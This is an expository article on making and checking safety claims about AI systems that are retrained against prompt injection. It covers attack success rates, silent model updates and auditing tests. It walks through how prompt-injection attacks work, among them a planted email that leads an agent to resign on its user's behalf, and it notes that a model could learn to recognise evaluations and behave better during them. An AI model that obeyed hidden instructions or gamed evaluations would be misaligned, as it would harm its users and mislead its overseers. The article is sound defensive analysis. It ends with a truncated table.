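# Making safety claims about AI systems that are continuously retrained against attacks

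## How AI systems are retrained against attacks, and what a safety claim about them says

Continuous hardening is a repeated cycle in which an AI developer looks for attacks that work on its system, retrains or patches the system against them, and releases the result. Makers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted this practice because their products became worth attacking once they could read a user's email, fill in forms and spend money.

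Developers also publish safety claims about these products. A safety claim is a statement that a named system resists a named kind of harm, from attackers with stated means, over a stated period. Hardening makes such claims difficult to maintain. Each round may well make the system safer, but it also replaces the version that testers measured, and the new version may have been trained on the attacks they used. Readers of a release report therefore still have to work out whether its results apply to the current product.

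### Attacks, defences and the system under attack

A jailbreak is an input from a user that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) will read while it works, and the instruction makes the agent act against the person it is working for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and safeguards of a model released that September, also covers "direct" prompt injection, where a user tries to override the instructions of the system's developer. The hidden kind is then called "indirect", though it is usually what "prompt injection" means without an adjective.

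A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces something severely unsafe, whereas a prompt injection can succeed by making the model do anything the user did not want, even answer in the wrong language, as *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. No single grader (a program that decides whether an attack worked) can cover that range of goals, so testers have to specify the attacker's goal for each scenario.

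A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system on its developer's behalf to find its failures. In adversarial training, the developer shows the model attacks that the red team found and rewards it for resisting them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the usual method for agents, in which developers run automated attack tools against the agent, collect the prompt injections that succeed, and retrain the agent on them.

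Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but users interact with the whole deployed system. That system includes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters and tools, and the routing that decides which model answers. For GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists classifiers that monitor the two larger models as they generate answers and can stop an unsafe one, scans of certain conversations, and automated checks for unsafe patterns across many conversations. An attack that gets past the model may still fail at one of these layers. A developer can also change how the system behaves without changing the weights.

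### One round of hardening: ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT Atlas*. Its agent mode viewed web pages and clicked and typed on the user's behalf. OpenAI has since scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions elsewhere, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, an unusually clear public account of a hardening loop.

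The loop starts with an attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained to write injections that work on the browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they succeed. This method suits the job because the reward comes late. Getting an agent to make a bank transfer, for example, takes many steps, and only the last one shows whether the attack has worked.

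The attacker can test an injection before committing to it. It sends the injection to a simulator, which runs the agent as if the agent had come across that text while working, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and submits it again, several times over. The record gives it much more information than a pass or fail result would. Outside attackers get less information because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, and the company relies on this advantage to find attacks before outsiders do.

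In one attack from this process, an email planted in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent opened the inbox, found the email, treated it as an instruction, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

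OpenAI then trains updated versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still succeed against the current agent. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved set of weights, which in this case OpenAI rolled out to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the attack records to guide changes outside the model, including changes to monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. It can also feed techniques that it sees real attackers using into this process. After the release, the search for attacks begins again, with the new checkpoint as the target.

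The post contains no attack success rate from before or after the update, no version number for the checkpoint, and no exact date. The release notes for December 2025 and January 2026 have no entry for the checkpoint, which makes this a mild case of a silent update.

OpenAI did not expect the loop to eliminate prompt injection. It wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It aimed instead to make attacks harder and more expensive. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes an open-source browser, had similarly warned in published research that all AI-powered browsers are open to attacks of this type. If they are right, an honest safety claim about such an agent has to describe how often attacks succeed and how expensive they are, because it cannot promise that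 the agent never obeys a hidden instruction.

The loop has since grown. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an attacker model that learns through self-play: OpenAI trains the attacker and a varied group of defender models at the same time. The attacker earns its reward by causing a real failure. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and also completing their original task, so that a defender gains nothing by refusing to do anything. Precursors of GPT-Red had a part in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Nor does the work stop at release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI committed to automated red teaming throughout deployment, and to reproducing, mitigating and retesting the jailbreaks that people report. (How fast a developer gets through those steps is the subject of a different sort of claim, about the process and not the model.)

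### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Testers calculate it in two ways, which can give very different results.

Suppose a red team writes ten scenarios, each with its own hidden instruction and forbidden action, and makes twenty attempts at each. If eight of the 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate per attempt is 4%. To measure success per scenario, the testers count how many of the ten scenarios had at least one successful attempt. That count depends on how the eight successes were spread across the scenarios.

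| Where the eight successes fell | Rate per attempt | Rate per scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in one scenario | 4% | 10% |
| Two in each of four scenarios | 4% | 40% |
| One in each of eight scenarios | 4% | 80% |

If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 56% for *p* = 0.04 and *k* = 20. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, and when a few easy ones account for most of the successes, the share of scenarios with at least one success is lower than the formula predicts.

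The right rate to use depends on the concern. A company that wants to know what share of the hostile pages its agent encounters will cause trouble needs the rate per attempt. The rate per scenario is more relevant to a user facing a determined attacker, who can send fifteen emails as easily as one.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show the size of the gap. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, counted per query, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested the model on 1,810 selected attacks and counted it as failing a scenario if any of 15 attempts succeeded. The model's estimated failure rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model.

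Counting alone does not explain the difference. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about 3%, well short of 8.5%. The same calculation for Sol, starting from its 3.77%, gives about 44%, well above the 27.0% that Gray Swan estimated. The two tests also used different attacks, so neither figure can replace the other.

### The five parts of a safety claim

"The agent resists prompt injection" is a claim that almost no evidence could refute. A single successful attack doesn't refute it, because "resists" allows exceptions and the claim doesn't specify which agent would have to fail. Published claims can be nearly as vague. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary released with Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". That sentence names two models, and the full system card has the numbers, but the sentence alone gives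 a reader nothing to check. A checkable claim has to specify five things.

A safety claim has to specify which system it covers. A model's name may not be enough. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the earlier one in its coding agent Codex and its ChatGPT Work product, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an addendum to the system card, distinguishes the two by month of release. The claim should also make clear whether the testers attacked the model alone or the deployed system. OpenAI disclosed that it ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, so those results cover only one of the layers of protection a real attacker would face.

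Anyone making a safety claim should also state which behaviour it covers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on 3.77% of indirect ones. The second rate is about 75 times the first, and "resists prompt injection" could refer to either. The claim should also cover how much useful work the system still does, because an agent that abandons its task whenever a page looks suspicious will score very well on resistance. Zorz notes that standard hardening methods can produce such agents.

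A rate also means little without a description of the attackers and their budget. On a copy of a public injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target, OpenAI found that human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A claim based on the human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 look far safer than it was. The budget includes the number of attempts, and it should also include access, meaning whether the attackers saw the agent's reasoning, could rehearse in a simulator, and could change their attack after watching how the defence behaved. Attackers who change their attack in this way are adaptive, while a static attack set is a list that testers use unchanged against every system.

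The claim must also state whether the testers counted attempts or scenarios, how many scenarios there were, and which grader they used. Graders make mistakes, and a large attack budget gives them more chances to do so. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks, it warned that at a high budget both the model and the grader have to be robust in every scenario, and it called the results "directional rather than definitive".

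Finally, the claim needs a date and a condition under which it lapses. OpenAI notes in the same card that it is "continually iterating on" its models, and that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots (fixed sets of weights) and may differ from the scores in earlier cards. A score reported for GPT-5.5 can therefore depend on when somebody ran the test.

With all five parts in place, and with invented figures, the vague claim might read like this:

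> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the same filters and confirmation prompts that customers have, carried out an instruction hidden in an email, web page or tool output in 18 of 200 scenarios (9%). It completed 93% of the same tasks when there was no attack. The attacker was an automated program that had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and could revise its attack up to 15 times per scenario. A scenario counted toward the 18 if the system's logs showed that the agent took the forbidden action at least once. The tests ran from 1 to 5 June 2026. The claim stops applying when the developer changes the model, the filters or the tools.

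This is clumsy but easy to prove wrong, which is its purpose. The Gray Swan result for Astra comes fairly close to the standard. It specifies a version of the model with safeguards enabled, kinds of harm (including data theft and unauthorised payments), a set of attacks, a limit of 15 attempts and a way of counting. It doesn't establish how long the 8.5% holds once OpenAI updates the model.

### From a published result to the system in use

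Even a complete safety claim is about a past test. People read it to learn about the system they are using now, and they rely on four premises, mostly without noticing, to infer this from the test.

1. The system tested is the system served. The weights, system prompt, filters, tools and routing that the testers attacked are the ones that users meet.
2. Others can repeat the result. A second team that runs the same attacks on the same system, with the same budget and the same scoring, gets about the same rate.
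3. The test attacks represent future ones. What the testers tried is a fair sample of what attackers will try after the result is out, including attackers who study the new defence and adapt to it. A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee this, because thousands of successful injections may be, as Zorz puts it, "the same trick" in new wording.
4. Attacks once blocked stay blocked. When the developer updates the system, for safety or for any other reason, the new version still resists what the old one resisted. The loss of such resistance is a regression, and OpenAI tests for it by trying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model.

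Therefore the published result describes the system in use. If one of the premises is false, this conclusion may still be true, but the published result is weaker evidence for it. How much weaker depends on which premise is false and by how much.

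## When the system tested is not the system in use

Version drift is any change to a deployed system after its evaluation, whether or not the system's name changes. It undermines the assumption that the system tested is the system in use.

### Drift, chance and changing traffic

A safety figure can also move when the system has not changed at all. Suppose an agent faces several kinds of attack. If *D*(*x*) is the share of attacks that are of kind *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that the agent gives in to an attack of that kind, the expected attack success rate is

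rate = Σ *D*(*x*) · *P*(*x*), summed over all kinds of attack.

Version drift can change *P*, which depends on the system, whereas *D* depends on what attackers and users do. Suppose 0.1% of crude injections and 10% of careful ones succeed against an agent. If 1% of the attacks are careful, the overall success rate is about 0.2%. If attackers improve and 20% of the attacks are careful, the rate is about 2.1%. A developer who watched only the overall rate might blame this tenfold rise on the latest update, even though the agent is the same as before.

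Chance affects every measurement, though not *D* or *P* themselves. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *the name is not the model*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, sent the same 100 harmful requests to one service twice, three days apart. The model's response switched between compliance and refusal on 36 of them, yet the overall rate of compliance was identical. Someone who compared only a handful of those answers could easily have concluded that the provider had replaced the model.

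OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes two aids OpenAI has offered developers for telling whether outputs differ by chance or because the system has changed. A seed is meant to make the model repeat its random choices, and a "system fingerprint" returned with the answer identifies the configuration behind the model. When the request, seed and fingerprint all match, the outputs should mostly match too, although OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. A new fingerprint means that something behind the model name has changed, but it doesn't identify what changed.

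### Names that stay the same

Developers call a model through an API (application programming interface), and each call includes a model name. That name may identify a single snapshot, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to different snapshots over time. A product name such as ChatGPT is less specific than either, because it covers an app with its own system prompt, filters and routing, and often several models.

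The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a snapshot. Starting with the 4.6 generation, Anthropic no longer puts dates in its identifiers.

OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias by design. Its documentation page, *Chat Latest*, offers no dated snapshot under that name that a developer could keep using. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. If a developer tested chat-latest in July and cited the result in December, the result would be three updates out of date. The description of the alias also changed, from ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model available to paying subscribers in August.

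Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes behind a name into three layers:

- Model-layer changes affect the weights, for example through further training.
- System-layer changes affect what surrounds the weights: system prompts, filters, retrieval of documents, tools, routing, and the amount of computing the model may spend on an answer.
- Surface-layer changes affect the product that users see. The chatbot may behave differently from the API, for instance, or the provider may swap models in the middle of a conversation.

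They define a silent update as a change that materially affects behaviour and the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. Drift is therefore not always silent. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had impaired how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. The models' behaviour changed under the same names, but OpenAI announced and dated the fix and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The chat-latest updates are harder to classify because they have dates but no version that an outsider could name.

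### Some hard cases

Adding a new filter in front of an unchanged model is version drift, even if the filter makes the system safer, because the old attack success rate was measured without it. Results for the model alone still hold. For example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the production safeguards, so a change of filter would not invalidate them. Filters can also differ between deployments at the same time. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. The same GPT-5 model is therefore part of two different deployed systems.

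Lower numerical precision is a less obvious case. A provider can store each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes the weights. The provider may regard this as the same model, but the weights in use are no longer exactly the ones the testers attacked. Abraham and Bucknall count it as a model-layer change. It may not affect resistance to attacks, but somebody has to test the compressed version to find out.

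Changing the system prompt can transform a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, and one of its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Checking the weights would not have revealed any of these changes.

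When a provider moves an alias to a new snapshot, users who call the alias get a different model, even though neither snapshot has changed. Users who call the old snapshot by its own identifier see no drift. A safety claim that names only an alias therefore does not specify which snapshot it covers.

Systems can also drift by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. During that period, two users who called the same model at the same moment could reach different systems. Anthropic's documentation now allows for milder changes. The company promises to keep the weights behind a model identifier fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers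 and sampling logic can change around them, so the whole system's resistance to attack can change even when the identifier does not.

### Models that learn while people use them

In all these cases, somebody at the company changed something, on purpose or not, but a model could also change through use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts two ways of running a model. Usually, the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, then evaluates and releases it. In continual learning, the model keeps updating its weights from live interactions, so the model in month six differs from the one the evaluators tested.

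The post follows an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and these conversations make it better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Users object when it refuses requests, many with good reason, so it learns that people who object are usually honest and refuses less. It may also learn to recognize formal evaluations and behave more carefully during them. All of this can happen without an attacker, because the effects of safety training aren't stored in a separate part of the network and later training can overwrite them.

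The post concludes that evaluations of such a model expire, with a "half-life" instead of a fixed end date. Continuous testing would not easily fix this, because a model that learns from every interaction would also learn from the tests. The post describes tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update as a hopeful direction, but notes that nobody has mature methods for this.

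A chatbot can remember a user's name without being retrained, because it looks the name up and its weights stay the same. The post gives a practical reason to distinguish memory from retraining, which is that a developer can delete a harmful document from the system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. When considering version drift, it makes sense to treat one user's stored memories as part of the input and the memory feature as part of the system. Even so, a tester who starts every attack with an empty memory hasn't tested the chatbot with the memories a long-standing user has built up.

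The post is less convincing about frozen models. It treats their evaluations as valid until the next release, which is true of the weights, but the filters and routing around them can change between releases, as Anthropic says of its own. The post also judged that continual learning at scale was still far off for the most advanced models. So systems under continuous hardening mostly change in discrete steps, and the practical question is whether anyone outside the company can see those changes.

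### The Silent Updates scorecard

In this field, a chain of custody is evidence that lets an outsider link a published evaluation to the system now in use. In 2026, Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run models made by others (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

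Their scorecard has 29 questions for the developers and four for hosts. The developer questions cover subjects such as version names, retirement of old models and links between evaluations and versions. Most questions score 0 or 1, and those with a numerical answer score up to 3. A developer can score at most 37 points, or fewer if a question does not apply. They fixed the scoring rules before they began, and used only public documents and ordinary API access. They recorded the source, date and supporting passage for each score, producing more than 270 records. Where documents had changed, they consulted archived copies from up to a year earlier.

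One rater did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike, but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The scores are a little more reliable for questions on which every company scored zero, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to those results.

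The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, with 23 out of 37. Cohere, with 22 out of an applicable 35, had a marginally higher percentage, and Meta came last with 8 points. The totals matter less than the pattern in the individual answers:

| What the researchers looked for | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| Model names in the API that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
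| Published safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that a customer can hold fixed | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for an outsider to verify that the system served is the system evaluated | 0 of 9 |
| Disclosure of the snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

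OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for several variants. The card calls the systems it tested "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not match the two sets of names. An auditor who queries a snapshot therefore cannot tell which scores, if any, apply to it.

Anthropic earned partial credit for naming what it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Those figures make sense as an upper limit on danger, but they do not describe the model that customers use.

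The zero for verification depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scorecard's written criterion is whether an outsider can map an API response to a published evaluation using public information, and a lenient rater might have given Anthropic that point too. In their analysis, the researchers apply a stricter test, which requires some means of confirming that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match the ones tested. No company offers this, because the model name that an API returns is only the provider's own statement. A zero means that outsiders have to take a company's word that it is serving what it tested, not that any company is serving something else.

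Two cases from the study show how much or how little a name can guarantee. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024, and over nineteen months it led to ten successive documented releases. Replicate works in the opposite way. It identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code that it computes from the files themselves, so that any change to the files produces a different code. An evaluator can write down the hash, return months later and request exactly that version. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, and a hash of one model's files would not cover filters that a company runs elsewhere. It nevertheless shows that a commercial service can tie a name permanently to one version, and that the missing link at other companies is largely a choice. (Abraham and Bucknall also propose a set of changes that would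 oblige a provider to disclose an update or evaluate the system again.)

### Behaviour that varies under one name

Missing documentation would matter little if the systems behaved the same at all times and in all places. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, combined a similar audit with experiments. The audit covered 13 companies (seven developers and six hosts) and found none whose public documents met its full standard. That standard requires a named version that the company evaluated, a version identifier visible in the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims.

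Its experiments consisted of four small probes of deployed systems:

- One looked at answers that neither refuse a risky request nor fulfil it but steer the user towards something safer. A grader that counts only refusals could misjudge them.
- Another compared different endpoints for the model DeepSeek V3. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.)
- A third tried different languages within a single deployment.
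- The last probed a system repeatedly over 30 days, with settings meant to remove random variation.

Behaviour varied by type of answer, place, language and time. Only the 30-day probe bears directly on version drift. If behaviour differs between languages, the test did not sample users' requests well, which would be a problem even if nobody ever updated the system. Endpoints may behave differently because they use different snapshots, precisions, system prompts or filters.

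None of the deployed systems had a public link to one evaluated version, so the researchers had no fixed baseline for measuring changes. Even when the 30-day probe detects a change, they cannot tell from it whether the cause was new weights, a new classifier or a change in the servers. Nor can they tell whether the earlier evaluation had covered the system in the first place.

In a starker case, the LessWrong study *the name is not the model* sent identical harmful requests to one Gemini model by two routes at the same time, and the model complied several times as often on one route as on the other. A gap remained in a later comparison of two routes that reported the same version string. The compliance rate for that string on one service also fell by about two-thirds over twelve days. The study covers one model, one intermediary and 100 prompts, most of them answered only once, and the author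 could not verify the intermediary's labels for the routes. It therefore shows that such gaps can exist, but not how common they are.

### Testing whether behaviour has changed

A developer who has both versions can compare them directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between two consecutive versions, where an outcome is a type of response such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Somebody should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of response stays the same, and chance variation between runs inflates it. The 36 changed decisions in the LessWrong study would have given a value of 36%, even though the overall rate did not change. It would be sensible to run the old version twice first, to see how often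 its outcomes differ by chance.

An outside auditor also has to decide when to stop testing. An auditor who watches a system for months wants to look at the evidence every day, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the auditor looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra look increases the chance of a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a test whose results the auditor can check at any time. It needs a set of prompts, answers from the earlier system and the current one, and a scoring function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. The scores from each system form a distribution.

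The test tries to refute the null hypothesis that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses. With ε = 0, any difference counts as a change, while a larger ε allows differences too small to matter. The researchers measure distance with a small neural network φ that turns each score into a number between fixed limits. The distance is the largest average gap that any network of this type can produce between the old system's scores and the new one's.

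The test then works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, the old system's answer gets a score *b* and the new system's answer a score *b*′, and the auditor multiplies the wealth by

*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / *e*^ε.

The network φ has trained only on earlier prompts, so each bet is fixed before the result is known. If φ has learned a real difference between the systems, φ(*b*) tends to exceed φ(*b*′) and the wealth grows. After each prompt, the network trains on the new scores before the next bet. The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

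Suppose the network finds an advantage that multiplies the wealth by a steady 1.01 per prompt when ε is zero. The wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. If the auditor had set ε to 0.01, the division by *e*^0.01 would cancel the gain, and the test would never raise an alarm. (Real wealth moves up and down, but the trend works in this way.)

The false-alarm guarantee follows from the same division. If the null hypothesis is true, the average of φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) is at most ε, so the average of the numerator is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never greater than *e*^ε, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the auditor's wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, if that wealth starts at 1, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of *ever* reaching 20, however long the test lasts. This bound covers the whole test, so the auditor can check the wealth after every prompt and stop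 at any time.

The researchers tried the test on three small open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning and saved ten versions along the way, then tested for a change in toxicity with ε = 0. For Llama, the test detected a change in even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions further from the original. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

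They also trained Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks not meant to make it toxic. With a strict tolerance, the test detected all five resulting models every time, and detection fell as the tolerance approached the true distance, as expected. The most toxic model of the whole set came from one of these groups, a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a reason to check safety after any retraining, even when the update has nothing to do with safety.

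Another experiment compared Llama's translations with those of Aya, a multilingual model that translates better, and the test nearly always detected the difference after 100 samples. The test therefore responds to improvement as well as deterioration, and a successful round of hardening could trigger an alarm as easily as a harmful one.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. The method also requires a scoring function, and nobody has a good one for behaviour such as deception. The auditor must also collect answers from the old system before the alias switches to a new one.

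Testing for prompt injection is harder still because failures are rare. At the 0.21% success rate that OpenAI reported for Astra, 300 attacks would succeed less than once on average. A conventional test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate would need about 11,000 attacks on each version. A few hundred prompts may be enough to notice a change in how a system generally responds, but far too few to certify that a very low attack success rate has held.

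### Watching token probabilities

Some methods test only whether the system has changed, without measuring its safety. Before a model picks its next token, it calculates a probability for every token it could pick. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These values contain much more information than the chosen token, but they fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, because servers process each request alongside other users' requests and on varying hardware.

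Chauvin and colleagues deal with the fluctuations by averaging. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. For each token they calculate the average log probability in each period, then average the absolute differences across tokens. To test whether the result could be chance, they pool the samples from the two periods, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

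In tests on altered open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. The low price let the researchers monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per endpoint every fourteen months. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, where a customer might expect the most stability, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed, and any of them could be a change of hardware rather than of the model.

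Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their later method needs only the output tokens. At temperature zero, the setting that makes a model as predictable as possible, the model should always pick the most probable token. But when two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny fluctuations decide between them, and repeated requests give both. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. They proved that as the temperature falls towards zero, a small change becomes almost undetectable on an ordinary prompt, while on a border input the signal grows without limit.

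To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each one 50 times as a reference and take three more samples each day. When two answers are equally likely, three samples are identical a quarter of the time, so they combine up to five prompts and require a change to persist for at least four days. Over 23 days, this method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

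Providers can prevent both tests, intentionally or not. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities or accept a custom temperature, so neither test works on it in the form described here.

### What an outside test cannot establish

It is easier to notice that an endpoint has changed than to establish which model it runs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examined whether customers can detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and concluded that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable. It found that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that random fluctuations defeat tests on log probabilities. This is compatible with the results of Chauvin and colleagues, who mostly compare an endpoint with its own past. A customer checking for substitution has to compare the endpoint with a reference copy, perhaps on different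 hardware, and has to assume that the provider is trying to hide the substitution.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a system prompt added by the provider can distort a model's text so much that a test wrongly indicates substitution. If the provider added this hidden prompt after the evaluation, it still counts as drift for a safety claim, even though the test misidentified it as substitution.

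A deceptive provider could recognize the auditor's queries and send them to the old model. *Trust from afar*, another ICML paper from 2026, studied this on GPT-2, a small model. One such deception passed a test built from repeated tokens, but a single more varied challenge exposed it. A backdoor passed every ordinary set of prompts, but one query designed around its trigger revealed it. The choice of queries mattered more than the kind of modification. Even so, according to the paper, no statistical test alone can rule out a switch during the audit. Auditors may also face a legal obstacle, since six of the nine developers in the Silent Updates study have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

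*Trust from afar* proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which a provider could prove facts about the computation behind a response without revealing the weights. The time needed to produce a proof is still a serious obstacle. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system took several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. A proof about the weights would also not cover the system prompt, the filters or the routing, and the LessWrong study suggests that a prompt or policy layer was a more likely cause of the gap between the two routes than different weights.

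## Why published safety results are hard to repeat

Outsiders might not be able to reproduce a provider's published attack success rate even if the provider could prove that it serves exactly the system it tested. They would also need the same attacks, attacker and grader (often called a judge), and continuous hardening tends to change all three.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

In a replay, a second team runs the same attacks on the same snapshot and checks whether it gets the same number. In a repetition, the team follows the same method but collects new attacks. In an independent confirmation, the team reaches the same conclusion by another method, such as paying outsiders a bounty for breaking the agent instead of running an automated attacker.

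In the invented example from earlier, an agent carried out hidden instructions in 18 of 200 scenarios. Replaying the same attacks and getting the same result would show that the developer counted correctly, but not how the agent handles attacks the developer never tried. A safety claim is about attackers with stated means, not one list of attacks, so testing it again requires new attacks. The new attackers should be about as capable as the original ones, because success rates can vary widely between attackers. In the same challenge, human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

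When a repetition gives a different rate, replaying the original attacks can help explain why. If they still succeed in 9% of scenarios and fresh ones succeed in 30%, the difference comes from the attacks. Without the replay, the cause could just as well be a change in the system or the grader. Independent confirmation matters most for broad conclusions, such as that an agent is safe enough to read a company's email, because these shouldn't depend on a single way of testing.

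### What a replay has to hold fixed

| To hold fixed | How hardening disturbs it |
| --- | --- |
| Snapshot | The developer replaces it and later retires it |
| Safeguards | The developer changes filters and prompts, sometimes without changing the model's name |
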